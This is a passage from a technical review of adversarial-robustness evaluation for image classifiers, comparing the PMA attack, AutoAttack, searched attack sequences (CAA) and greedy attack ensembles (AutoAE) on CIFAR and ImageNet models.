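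Like cross-entropy but unlike DLR, this loss is vulnerable to rescaled scores, but it works better than the older losses on models with ordinary scores. When used in APGD, it lowered robust accuracy on eleven ImageNet models by an average of 1.22 points compared with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the score difference. On ten CIFAR-10 models, the improvement was between 0.06 and 0.65 points.

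PMA takes its step-by-step procedure from the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack, which Ma and colleagues designed for what they call imbalanced gradients. An attacker can increase z_max − z_y by raising the wrong class's score or by lowering the correct one's. On some models, one of these goals has a much larger gradient than the other, and that larger gradient points the wrong way. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a single-number "image", x = 0, which the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and 2. The correct class's score falls fastest to the right, so PGD moves x to +2, where the classifier is still correct. Moving left would raise the wrong class's score and lead to the errors, but that gradient is too weak to affect the outcome.

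MD therefore splits its run into two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps it optimises only one of the two goals, and for the remaining 80 it maximises the full difference. In each stage the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks smoothly to zero. If the attack restarts, it alternates between the two goals in the first stage. PMA does the same with probabilities in place of scores and 25 steps in the first stage. PMA's main results come from a single run, which, according to the published algorithm, spends its first 25 steps lowering p_y and never raises p_max alone. On three CIFAR-10 and three ImageNet models, varying the length of the first stage between 15 and 30 steps changed robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points.

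PMA was tested on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench models, at a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table shows robust accuracy under PMA minus robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so a negative figure means PMA was the stronger attack.

| Dataset | Models | Smallest difference | Largest difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
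| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.12 |

The median gap over all 29 models is 0.10 points. AutoAttack beat PMA on 26 models, tied on one CIFAR-10 model and lost on two others. Its advantage is very unlikely to be chance, even though many of the models share test images. But it is small for an ensemble that takes about thirty times as long to run, and much smaller than the gain from a better loss on ImageNet.

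A single untargeted run may not always come this close. On the eleven older defenses without diagnosed gradient problems, MD was usually within 0.8 points of AutoAttack, but on two of them it was more than 2 points behind. Running MD once for each wrong class matched AutoAttack on all eleven, with differences from −0.05 to 0.08 points. PMA has a better loss than MD, but the 29 models do not include the two on which MD fell behind.

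The other reason is a test on five ImageNet models that used photographs from a filtered collection of a million captioned web images instead of the ImageNet test set. These images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the model's own prediction. PMA failed on more images than AutoAttack on all five models, by 0.10 to 0.42 percentage points on four and by 0.76 on the fifth. AutoAttack ran on a random 10,000 of the photographs, and it is unclear whether PMA ran on the same ones. If it did not, sampling error could account for most of these gaps.

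### Adding sixteen more attacks

PMA and AutoAttack could also score alike because they miss the same images. The same experiments address this with an ensemble built by adding 16 other attacks to PMA, one at a time, on the ten CIFAR-10 models. In the table, RWRN and WRN are types of wide residual network, and several entries share an architecture but differ in training.

| Model | AutoAttack | PMA | PMA + APGD-T | All 17 attacks | Gain of all 17 over PMA |
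|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. RWRN-70-16 | 71.10% | 71.10% | 71.05% | 71.00% | 0.10 |
| 2. WRN-70-16 | 70.70% | 70.67% | 70.61% | 70.56% | 0.11 |
| 3. Mixing | 68.06% | 68.43% | 67.91% | 67.07% | 1.36 |
| 4. WRN-28-10 | 67.75% | 67.72% | 67.63% | 67.57% | 0.15 |
| 5. WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.32% | 67.20% | 67.20% | 0.12 |
| 6. WRN-70-16 | 66.59% | 66.80% | 66.57% | 66.52% | 0.28 |
| 7. WRN-70-16 | 66.14% | 66.24% | 66.09% | 66.04% | 0.20 |
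| 8. WRN-70-16 | 65.89% | 65.95% | 65.86% | 65.82% | 0.13 |
| 9. WRN-A4 | 65.78% | 65.87% | 65.72% | 65.68% | 0.19 |
| 10. WRN-106-16 | 64.68% | 64.69% | 64.60% | 64.52% | 0.17 |

On nine of the ten models, the 16 additional attacks lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.28 points beyond PMA alone, or 10 to 28 images out of 10,000. On the tenth, Mixing, they lowered it by 1.36 points.

Most of the gain came early. After PMA and the first four additions, the last twelve attacks together contributed at most 0.05 points on each of the nine ordinary models, and nothing on one of them. The order in which attacks are added affects how much of the gain is attributed to each, but not the total.

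The full set achieves these gains with about forty times as many steps as PMA, because three of the added attacks target nine classes each. The comparison has no equal-budget control, which would give PMA forty full-length runs from different starting points. The closest available test divided a fixed total of 100 steps among several restarts. Five restarts of 20 steps each left robust accuracy 0.23 to 0.46 points higher than one run of 100, so at that budget searching longer works better than restarting. The test doesn't measure what forty full-length runs would add. Until someone runs that control, the 0.10 to 0.28 points are an upper limit on what the variety of these 17 attacks contributes over PMA for the same number of steps.

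The set of 17 attacks is also less varied than its size suggests. Apart from FAB, every member is a version of PGD or APGD with different losses, step-size rules and targets. The set includes no attacks that work without gradients, such as Square. Adding more gradient attacks would not break images on which all gradient methods fail. The results for the full set are therefore good evidence that further gradient attacks of this kind would lower robust accuracy only a little, but weaker evidence about how far it could fall under any attack.

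For practical use, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* recommends a pair of attacks, PMA and APGD-T. The pair beat AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points (0.06 on average), in about a quarter of the time. Both combinations include APGD-T, so the difference comes from replacing APGD-CE, FAB-T and Square with PMA. On the nine ordinary CIFAR-10 models, adding the other 15 attacks in the large set improved on the pair by no more than 0.08 points.

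The pair's gain over its stronger member is harder to determine because the published comparison has no score for APGD-T alone. PMA is described there as the strongest individual attack, but the other attacks listed are untargeted, except perhaps FAB. APGD-T is part of AutoAttack and on its own usually comes within a few hundredths of a point of AutoAttack's result, so it is probably the stronger member of the pair on many of these models. The gain over the stronger member cannot exceed the gain over PMA, which was 0.05 to 0.23 points on the nine ordinary CIFAR-10 models. It was at least 0.02 points on each of them, unless APGD-T alone did better than AutoAttack.

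### Why the Mixing model is different

The Mixing model comes from Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. Adversarial training usually makes a classifier worse on unaltered images. To avoid this, they combine two classifiers, an accurate one that is easy to attack and a robust one from adversarial training. For each class, the combined model outputs

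log( (1 − α) · p_acc + α · p_rob )

where p_acc and p_rob are the probabilities from the accurate and the robust classifier. A third network, the mixing network, reads internal features of both classifiers and sets the weight α separately for each image. Ideally α is low for an unaltered image, so that the accurate classifier decides, and high for an attacked one. The version on the leaderboard labels 95.23% of unaltered images correctly, more than any of the other nine models.

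This design gives an attacker more than one way to succeed. Suppose an attack makes the accurate classifier give a wrong class a probability of 1, while the robust classifier still gives the correct class 0.90 and the wrong one 0.05. With α = 0.6, the correct class gets 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 and the wrong one gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43, so the combined model is right. With α = 0.5, they get 0.45 and 0.525, so the combined model is wrong. An attacker can succeed by lowering α slightly without weakening the robust classifier, or by attacking the robust classifier while α stays high. Bai and colleagues found that changes aimed at the robust classifier are mostly harmless to the accurate one, so the two routes require different changes to the image.

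An attack that follows one gradient from one starting point tends to follow one of these routes, and it may get stuck where another would have worked. This could explain why different attacks break different images on this model. The outlier is reported without explanation in the PMA experiments, but the figures for individual attacks fit this account. Adding one run of PGD with the same loss to PMA lowered robust accuracy by 0.38 points on the Mixing model and by 0 to 0.05 points on the other nine. The two attacks have the same final goal but take different paths, so PMA apparently missed many breakable images because of its path.

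The choice of loss also matters much more here. After 100 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 5.4 points higher with cross-entropy than with DLR, compared with at most 2.0 points higher on the other nine. The two plain cross-entropy attacks added almost nothing to PMA (0.01 and 0.03 points), while APGD-T added about half a point.

How the mixing network was trained may also contribute. Bai and colleagues included some images altered by untargeted and targeted APGD in its training data, but left out FAB and Square to save time. The network works much like a detector of attacked images, and they note that such detectors work against the attacks they were trained on but not necessarily against others. A large set of attacks is more likely to include some that the network fails to detect.

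This cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar model on the ImageNet leaderboard shows a similar pattern. That model, *MixedNUTS*, also mixes an accurate and a robust classifier, and its paper's title calls the method "training-free". It has the largest gap between PMA and AutoAttack of the eleven ImageNet models, at 0.34 points, while the others are all at 0.16 or below. Cross-entropy is again much weaker than DLR on it, by 6.5 points. It is also the model with the 0.76-point gap on the web photographs. The shared pattern suggests that mixing itself makes these two classifiers harder for any single attack to search. The full set of 17 attacks ran only on the CIFAR-10 models, so how much it would gain on this one is unknown.

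The Mixing model is not a broken defense. Bai and colleagues prove that the combined model keeps the robust classifier's label whenever α is at least one half and the robust classifier's lead over every other class stays at or above (1 − α)/α for all allowed changes. In the example, α = 0.6 requires a lead of 0.67, and the robust classifier's lead is 0.85. Bai and colleagues also tested a simpler version, with a fixed α, for signs of gradient masking. If gradients through the combined model were useless, attacks computed on one of the two classifiers and transferred to the combined model should have done better than attacks computed on the combined model itself. The transferred attacks did worse when α was above 0.55. But that test did not include the mixing network, which provides the additional route for an attack.

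The additional attacks lower the model's rank among the ten from third under AutoAttack to fifth under all 17 attacks together. The full set brings its robust accuracy 0.99 points below AutoAttack's figure, compared with 0.07 to 0.18 points for the other nine models.

A single attack might achieve much of this gain. Bai and colleagues built an adaptive version of AutoAttack with an extra term in its APGD loss that pushes α down. None of the 17 losses has such a term. An attack designed to use both routes, or PMA with many restarts, could break many of the 136 images that PMA missed and the other attacks broke. The published experiments include neither control, so the gain of 1.36 points shows that one run of PMA is not enough on this model, but it doesn't show that doing better requires many different attacks.

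### Whether PMA is really a single attack

PMA switches objectives after 25 steps, so one could object that it is already a short sequence of attacks. If so, the small gap between PMA and AutoAttack would show only that one combination is nearly as good as another.

PMA takes its procedure from MD, whose first stage Ma and colleagues describe as a way to find a good starting point. On that view, PMA is a single attack with a carefully chosen start, comparable to PGD from a random point. PMA also takes no more steps than APGD-CE.

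The two-stage procedure makes a large difference. When APGD used PMA's loss for all 100 steps, robust accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 models was 0.59 to 0.79 points higher than under PMA. Replacing MD's loss with PMA's inside the two-stage procedure typically lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points. If the change of goal counts as composition, then composition at a fixed number of steps gained more here than adding 16 attacks did on any model but Mixing. But PMA also differs from APGD in its step sizes, because it returns to a large step size at the start of the second stage. An experiment that kept this schedule and used the full loss in both stages would separate the two effects, but the published results do not include one.

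The same experiments include an attack that is a single attack by any definition, because it keeps the same loss for all 100 steps and has no targets or stages. It is ordinary PGD with a loss called MIFPE, which Yu and Xu designed to limit the damage that rounding errors do to gradients. On 27 of the 29 models, robust accuracy under this attack was 0.12 to 0.53 points higher than under AutoAttack. On the other two, which are mixed classifiers, it was 0.90 and 4.22 points higher.

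## Searched attack sequences and what the chaining adds

Mao and colleagues' Composite Adversarial Attacks (CAA) uses a computer search to choose the attacks in a sequence, their settings and their order, whereas people chose AutoAttack's members by hand. On four well-defended CIFAR-10 models, the CAA sequence gains 0.4 to 1.3 points over its strongest component, far more than AutoAttack gains over APGD-T. Much of CAA's gain seems to come from a weak baseline, and the only direct test of chaining on an ordinary robust model showed no benefit in robust accuracy.

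### How CAA builds a sequence

CAA writes a sequence of N attacks as

s(x) = A_N( … A₂( A₁(x; ε₁, t₁); ε₂, t₂ ) … ; ε_N, t_N )

where Aₙ is the attack in position n, εₙ is the largest change it may make and tₙ is its number of steps. Re-projection after each attack keeps the image within the overall budget.

Under the ℓ∞ distance, the search can choose from six attacks. Two of them, PGD and a version with momentum, follow the gradient of cross-entropy. The margin-loss attack uses PGD to maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. The multi-target attack runs PGD once for each of nine wrong classes, each time maximising that class's score minus the correct class's, much like APGD-T. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, and SPSA estimates gradients from the model's outputs. A seventh option leaves the image unchanged, so the search can produce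 shorter sequences. Attacks that need a step size set it with an automatic rule based on APGD's.

The search minimises

L(s) = −(number of images that s breaks) + α · (t₁ + … + t_N)

with α = 0.001 for ℓ∞ attacks. Mao and colleagues added the second term because they wanted attacks that are cheap as well as strong. As written, it hardly matters. Three gradient attacks with the maximum of 200 steps each add 0.6 to L, and a single extra broken image subtracts 1. Computation can therefore only decide between sequences that break the same number of images. The formula also counts each step of the multi-target attack once, although the attack needs nine gradient evaluations per step.

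Each attack can have one of eight magnitudes and one of eight step counts, so the number of possible sequences is

(8 × 8 × number of attacks)^N

With seven options per position and three positions, this is 448³, or about 90 million. CAA explores them with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm:

1. Draw 20 random sequences and compute L for each.
2. Choose parents by comparing randomly drawn sequences and keeping the better ones.
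3. Swap parts between parents, so that a new sequence may take its first attack from one parent and the rest from the other.
4. Change some attacks, magnitudes or step counts at random.
5. Add ten new sequences made this way, rank them with the old ones and discard the worst.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 40 generations and return the sequence with the lowest L.

The search tries about 20 + 40 × 10 = 420 sequences, roughly one in 200,000 of the possible sequences. To produce CAA_dic, Mao and colleagues run a new search on each model under test. For CAA_sub, they searched on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model and reused the resulting sequence everywhere.

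### Results on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues tested seven defenses on all 10,000 test images at ε = 8/255. AdvTrain is standard adversarial training. TRADES, AdvPT and Semi-Adv are close variants of it; AdvPT starts from a pre-trained model, and Semi-Adv adds unlabelled images. MMA adapts the size of the training perturbations to each image, JEM trains the classifier to model the images as well as label them, and PCL pushes the classes' internal features apart. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

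| Defense | Best single attack | Plain ensemble | CAA_sub | CAA_dic | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrain | 50.12 | 49.58 | 49.18 | 49.18 | 49.25 |
| TRADES | 52.01 | 51.51 | 51.19 | 51.10 | 51.28 |
| AdvPT | 55.23 | 55.02 | 54.82 | 54.69 | 54.92 |
| Semi-Adv | 60.74 | 60.12 | 59.45 | 59.38 | 59.53 |
| MMA | 41.85 | 41.56 | 40.87 | 40.69 | 41.44 |
| JEM | 9.12 | 8.33 | 7.47 | 7.28 | 8.15 |
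| PCL | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Subtracting the CAA_sub column from the others gives its gains in points:

| Defense | Over best single attack | Over plain ensemble | Over AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrain | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| TRADES | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| AdvPT | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Semi-Adv | 1.29 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| MMA | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| JEM | 1.65 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
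| PCL | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

CAA_sub beat AutoAttack on all seven models, which would be unlikely if the two were equally strong. But on four of them the advantage is only seven to ten images in 10,000. It is larger on the other three, MMA, JEM and PCL, where individual attacks are also less reliable. On MMA, robust accuracy is 50.04% under PGD and 41.44% under AutoAttack. JEM and PCL have little robustness left under either AutoAttack or CAA_sub. Running a new search on each model improved on CAA_sub by at most 0.19 percentage points, and by 0.09 on average.

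The searched sequences gain much more over the best single attack than over AutoAttack because that single attack, the multi-target attack with 100 steps per target, is weak. It trails AutoAttack by 0.31 to 1.21 points on the first four models, whereas APGD-T never trailed by more than 0.30 points on the sixteen models that Croce and Hein's re-evaluation left roughly unchanged. Both attacks use nine targets and 100 steps, so the different losses or implementations must account for most of the difference. If APGD-T had been in the pool and had trailed AutoAttack by 0.30 points on AdvTrain, a sequence that left 49.18% robust accuracy would have beaten its strongest member by 0.37 points instead of 0.94.

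The same experiments include ODI-PGD, a single attack from outside the pool. It runs PGD with 20 restarts, each beginning with ten steps that vary the model's output scores. ODI-PGD beat the best attack in the pool on all seven defenses. CAA_sub beat ODI-PGD by 0.10 to 0.19 points on the first four defenses and by 0.53 to 1.15 on the other three. CAA_sub uses 800 gradient evaluations and ODI-PGD uses 3,200, so on the well-defended models this comparison shows CAA_sub's lower compute use more clearly than its greater strength.

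CAA_sub did better against AutoAttack on six further models that Mao and colleagues trained. It beat AutoAttack by 0.19 to 0.45 points on three other CIFAR-10 architectures, and by 0.25 to 0.45 points on classifiers of house numbers, handwritten digits and CIFAR-100 images. On most newer CIFAR-10 models, even the set of 17 attacks built around PMA beat AutoAttack by less than 0.2 points. Either the six models are harder for AutoAttack or something in the setup favours CAA. Mao and colleagues give no scores for the best single attack or the plain ensemble on the six models, so it is impossible to tell how much the combination contributed.

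Under the ℓ2 distance with a budget of 0.5, CAA_sub beat AutoAttack by 0.04 points on an adversarially trained model and by 0.11 on MMA. Its ℓ2 sequence runs the multi-target attack for 100 steps, PGD for 125, and then DDN for 1,000. DDN shrinks the change to the input whenever the attack succeeds. Longer sequences helped least under ℓ2 because, according to Mao and colleagues, adding attacks there just means taking more optimisation steps.

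### What the sequence consists of

The ℓ∞ version of CAA_sub has three parts, all at the full magnitude of 8/255:

| Position | Attack | Steps | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-target, nine targets | 50 | 450 |
| 2 | Multi-target, nine targets | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | Margin loss | 125 | 125 |

Of the total of 800, 675 go to the attack that is also the best single one. The second run starts from the first run's output with a new step-size schedule, so it may work much like a restart. The searches on the six other models and on ImageNet also chose the multi-target attack for two of the three positions.

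The search makes little use of the additional positions in longer sequences. With five attacks, it kept the first two and ended with PGD limited to 2/255 and a single FGSM step of 1/255. Robust accuracy fell as sequences grew longer, but each added attack also added steps.

The best single attack uses 900 evaluations, 100 more than CAA_sub, so a larger budget cannot explain CAA_sub's 0.94-point gain. How the single attack spends its budget might explain it, since it makes one long run per target and nobody has tested whether several shorter runs would do better. A fair restart control would use CAA_sub's budget of 800 evaluations. It would run the multi-target attack for 50 steps per target, then for 25 from new random starting points, and spend the remaining 125 evaluations on about 14 more steps per target. A second control that starts the 25-step run from the first run's output would show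 whether the better starting point matters. Mao and colleagues report neither control, but if either reached about 49.2%, the sequence would not need a second kind of attack.

They also pool results from within the sequence, and their two descriptions of how they do this differ. According to the preprint, they keep all intermediate results, which for three attacks means three outputs per image. In the published version, Mao and colleagues instead pool every "sub-policy", meaning every shorter sequence that remains when some attacks are skipped. Three attacks have seven such sequences, counting the full one. To run them all, the first attack must run once, the second from two different images and the third from four. On an image that nothing breaks, this takes

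450 + 2 × 225 + 4 × 125 = 1,400

gradient evaluations, 75% more than the 800 in the results. The figure of 800 fits the preprint's description. If the published description is correct, CAA already contains a plain ensemble of its own members and costs more than Mao and colleagues report.

### Chaining against a plain ensemble

Mao and colleagues' plain ensemble of the multi-target attack, PGD and the margin-loss attack also uses 800 evaluations. On AdvTrain it gained 0.54 points over the best single attack with 100 fewer evaluations, so more than half of CAA's 0.94-point gain does not require chaining. The other 0.40 points may come from chaining, from replacing PGD with a second multi-target run, or from dividing the steps differently.

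Chaining helps less consistently when the attacker cannot compute gradients on the target model. Mao and colleagues tested six pairs of CIFAR-10 models, running a new search for each pair, generating altered images on one model and trying them on the other. The searched sequence beat the plain ensemble on five pairs, by 0.08 to 0.60 points, and lost by 0.16 on the sixth.

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, tested the effect of chaining separately from the choice of attacks. In their search, each attack can start from either the original image or the output of any earlier attack. They took three attacks with the same types, order and step counts as CAA_sub and tried all six ways of connecting them, using 500 images and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

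| Second attack starts from | Third attack starts from | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | Original image | 27.0% | 303 s |
| Original image | First output | 27.0% | 288 s |
| Original image | Second output | 27.0% | 288 s |
| First output | Original image | 26.8% | 273 s |
| First output | First output | 27.0% | 257 s |
| First output | Second output | 27.0% | 258 s |

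The plain ensemble in the top row and the full chain in the bottom row left the same robust accuracy, but the chain took 15% less time. A mixture of the two gave the best result, by only one image.

This is the right comparison for testing whether chaining helps, but it covers only one model and few images. Mao and colleagues' gap on AdvTrain was 0.4% of all images. If chaining broke that many more images here, a sample of 500 would still contain none of them about 13% of the time.

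A second test connected four attacks in all 24 possible ways against a much weaker defense, which combines a small ResNet with a regularisation method. The plain ensemble and the full chain again left the same robust accuracy, 3.6%, and the chain took about half the time. The other connections left between 3.0% and 5.0%. Sun and colleagues take the 3.0% as evidence that searching for the best connection lowers robust accuracy, but the lowest of 24 scores on the same 500 images is partly due to luck. The scores also show no general advantage for chaining. Robust accuracy averaged 3.65% across the 12 connections in which the second attack started from the original image, and 3.95% across the 12 in which it started from the first attack's output.

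### Running CAA again

Sun and colleagues also compared their method with CAA on 500 images per model. They ran the published sequence (CAA_sub) and repeated the search with their own implementation because Mao and colleagues had not released the search code. Their search allowed four attacks instead of three.

Their separate AutoAttack results also allow a comparison between CAA and AutoAttack. Ten of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models are ordinary robust models under ℓ∞. The published sequence did worse than AutoAttack on seven of these (by one to three images), tied on two, and did better on one (by one image). The sequences from the repeated search did worse on all ten, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Under ℓ2, both versions did worse than AutoAttack on all four ordinary models.

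These results neither confirm nor refute Mao and colleagues' advantage over AutoAttack. An advantage of 0.1 points is half an image in a sample of 500. Scores for the same model also vary between Sun and colleagues' experiments. Under their method, a model trained with MART, another variant of adversarial training, scores 56.4% in one comparison and 57.0% in another. The results do count against any consistent advantage of half a point or more.

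Sun and colleagues' own searches gained little over AutoAttack on ordinary CIFAR models. Under ℓ∞, the attacks they found for each of twelve such models beat AutoAttack by one image on three models and tied it on the other nine. Under ℓ2, they gained one or two images on each of five models. The gains were larger on some weak defenses.

For the standard adversarially trained ResNet-50, their search found an attack that runs the multi-target attack for 100 steps and then takes one FGSM step, with both starting from the original image. FGSM alone leaves about 61% accuracy on this model, so it can hardly have added anything to the multi-target attack. The combined attack left 50.6%, compared with 50.8% for AutoAttack and 51.0% for the published CAA sequence.

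Mao and colleagues found the opposite, with the sequence 0.94 points stronger than the 100-step multi-target attack. Their model was also produced by Madry and colleagues' method and may be the same one Sun and colleagues attacked. A gain of that size would mean about five more broken images in 500, but in Sun and colleagues' test the sequence broke two fewer. The two groups used different losses inside the multi-target attack, and Sun and colleagues' sample is small. Still, the reversal suggests that CAA's gain over its strongest component depends heavily on how well that component was implemented.

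### Does the search algorithm matter?

Mao and colleagues compared four ways of searching:

| Search method | Robust accuracy | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 random sequences | 52.09% | 8 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% | 5 GPU-days |
| Bayesian optimisation | 50.02% | 5 GPU-days |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% | 3 GPU-days |

The paper does not name the model, but NSGA-II's score equals CAA's on AdvTrain. If it was AdvTrain, random search and reinforcement learning both did worse than the best single attack, the multi-target attack, which left 50.12% accuracy, and Bayesian optimisation did only 0.10 points better.

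The random search was also a weak baseline because it tried 100 sequences, while NSGA-II tried about 420. Its score is surprisingly poor even for 100 sequences. With the published settings, each position in a random sequence would have a 1-in-56 chance of holding the multi-target attack at full magnitude, so about five of 100 three-attack sequences should contain it. The best of the 100 should then score close to that attack alone, but it was two points worse. The random search may have drawn magnitudes from a continuous range, in which case almost no attack would have used its full budget. Sun and colleagues found that low magnitudes weakened CAA's random starting sequences, and they began their own search with every attack at full magnitude.

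In *A^3D*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) compared five search methods under the same limits of three attacks and 50 steps per attack. They searched on one adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested the resulting sequences on other models, using 500 CIFAR-10 images for each. The table covers the five ordinary robust models under ℓ∞, and its "single attack" column gives the best result from FGSM, PGD, the momentum attack and the margin-loss attack. AWP, like MART, is a variant of adversarial training. Particle swarm optimisation and differential evolution, like NSGA-II, improve a population of candidates step by step.

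| Model | Single attack | Local search | Random search | NSGA-II | Particle swarm | Differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 53.2% | 53.4% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.2% | 50.8% |
| WRN-28-10, AWP | 59.8% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 59.6% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| WRN-34-10, AWP | 55.4% | 55.6% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| WRN-28-10, MART | 58.0% | 58.0% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 56.6% |
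| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 52.4% | 52.6% | 52.4% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 51.6% |

Differential evolution beat the next best search on every model, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. It was also the only method whose sequence included the multi-target attack at full magnitude. The particle swarm optimisation sequence included that attack at 7/255 with 19 steps, and the sequences from the other three methods left it out. The sequences from those three methods, each tested on five models, improved on the best single attack by more than one image in only two of 15 comparisons.

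The ℓ2 results support the same explanation, since all five methods found sequences that begin with the multi-target attack at full magnitude. Their scores differed by at most 0.8 points on the ResNet-50 and 0.4 points on the other four models. The search algorithm seems to matter mostly because some searches miss the strongest attack in the pool. Someone who already knows which attack is strongest could select it without a search.

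Sun and colleagues did not run the multi-target attack alone, so it is unknown how much the sequence found by differential evolution gained over it. The sequence did not clearly beat AutoAttack. In their memetic-algorithm experiments, they report AutoAttack scores for what appear to be the same five models and images, at almost the same budget. The sequence matches AutoAttack on four of the models and breaks one fewer image on the fifth.

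### The two-point gains on ImageNet

CAA's largest reported gains on robust models are on ImageNet. At a budget of 4/255, Mao and colleagues report that an adversarially trained model has 40.03% accuracy under AutoAttack and 38.30% under CAA_sub, a gain of 1.73 points. On a model with feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's internal features, the accuracies are 21.54% and 19.41%, a gain of 2.13 points. These gains are about twenty times those on the four well-defended CIFAR-10 models. Under ℓ2 with a budget of 3, the gain is 1.12 points on an adversarially trained model and 0.16 on one trained with free adversarial training, which takes less compute.

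Mao and colleagues suggest that ImageNet leaves more room for combining attacks because it has more classes and larger images, and individual attacks produce more varied results there. This is plausible because an attack with nine targets covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, so another attack has more chances to find an error that the first one missed. But the comparison has no scores for the best single attack or the plain ensemble, so it cannot show whether the gain comes from variety, from chaining or from one component that happens to be strong on these models.

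Mao and colleagues say that they evaluated on 1,000 images, but a single run on that many images can only give multiples of 0.1%, so it cannot produce the reported 40.03%, 21.54% or 19.41%. They may have averaged several runs, or some of the figures may come from a different set of images. A gap of two points could easily arise by chance if AutoAttack and CAA ran on different samples of 1,000 images, but it would be much harder to dismiss if they ran on the same sample and their results differed by about 20 images.

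Later experiments have found no similarly large gain. The pair of PMA and APGD-T beat AutoAttack by at most 0.15 points on eleven ImageNet models. Sun and colleagues searched for attacks on three ImageNet models and tested them on 400 images. Their attack fooled one fewer image than AutoAttack on the first model and tied with it on the second. On the third it gained 0.37 points, which would be one and a half images. None of these experiments used Mao and colleagues' two ImageNet models, so they do not rule out a large gain on those models. Testing for one would require running the published sequence, the multi-target attack with an equal budget, and AutoAttack on the same images.

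## Ensembles selected by search

Searching for a plain ensemble is easier than searching for a sequence of attacks, which is what CAA does. Every attack in an ensemble starts from the original image, so an evaluator can run each candidate once, record which images it breaks, and calculate the score of any ensemble from those records. On well-defended CIFAR-10 models, ensembles found this way rarely beat AutoAttack by more than 0.1 points. The larger gains come mostly from ImageNet and from models facing a kind of attack they were not trained to resist.

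### Why returns diminish

Let f(S) be the number of images that at least one attack in the set S breaks. Adding an attack cannot reduce f, which makes the function monotone. It is also submodular. For any attack a, and any set S contained in a larger set T,

f(S ∪ {a}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {a}) − f(T)

The left side is the number of images that attack a breaks and S misses, and the right side is the number that a breaks and T misses. T includes every attack in S, so S misses every image that T misses. Adding a to the larger ensemble therefore never breaks more new images than adding it to the smaller one.

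The inequality compares the same attack in two ensembles, so the fifth attack added can still break more new images than the fourth if a strong attack follows a weak one. But if the evaluator always adds the attack that breaks the most new images, the gains never increase from one attack to the next. The gains from the set of 17 attacks built around PMA shrank in much the same way.

Attack sequences lack this property because an attack may gain more when it starts from another attack's output. The theory in this section therefore covers only ensembles.

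### Choosing attacks by gain per unit of cost

If all attacks cost the same, the natural greedy rule is to keep adding the one that breaks the most new images. If costs differ, the rule divides the number of new images by the added cost. Suppose an evaluator has three attacks:

| Attack | Queries per image | Images broken alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 380 |
| C | 1,800 | 450 |

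A breaks 200 images per 100 queries, B about 127 and C 25, so the greedy rule picks A first. A has already broken 365 of the 380 images that B breaks, so B would add 15, or 5 per 100 queries. A has also broken 390 of the 450 images that C breaks, so C would add 60, or 3.3 per 100 queries. The rule therefore picks B next. C also breaks 12 of the 15 images that B added, so it now adds 48 images instead of 60. Together, the three attacks break 463 images and use 2,300 queries.

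With a budget of 2,000 queries, the greedy rule selects an ensemble that breaks fewer images than C alone. It chooses A and B first, which leaves 1,500 queries, too few to run C. The resulting ensemble breaks 415 images, while C alone would have broken 450, and A and C together 460.

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built AutoAE, an ensemble search that applies this rule by counting new images broken per gradient step. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, they prove that a greedy ensemble using T steps in total breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many images as the best ensemble of T steps. The bound follows from submodularity. Suppose the best ensemble breaks M images and the greedy one has broken m so far. Adding all the best ensemble's members to the greedy one would break at least M − m new images, so at least one member would break (M − m)/T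 or more new images per step. The greedy rule therefore picks an attack that breaks at least that many per step. If the attack takes t steps, the shortfall M − m shrinks to at most (1 − t/T) times its previous size. After all T steps, the shortfall is at most M/e.

When all attacks use the same amount of the budget, this is a classic result that Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978, according to the survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026). When attacks use different amounts, the guarantee is limited because T is the number of steps the ensemble actually used, not the budget the evaluator set. AutoAE stops as soon as its next choice would exceed the budget. In the example, it would return A and B after 500 queries. No other choice of attacks does better with 500 queries, so the guarantee holds, but it does not cover the 1,500 queries left over.

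*A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) points out that the greedy rule guarantees no fixed fraction of the best result achievable with the whole budget. For example, if one attack breaks one image with one query and another breaks 900 images with 1,000 queries, the greedy rule picks the first because it breaks more images per query. With a budget of 1,000 queries, it then has too few left to run the second.

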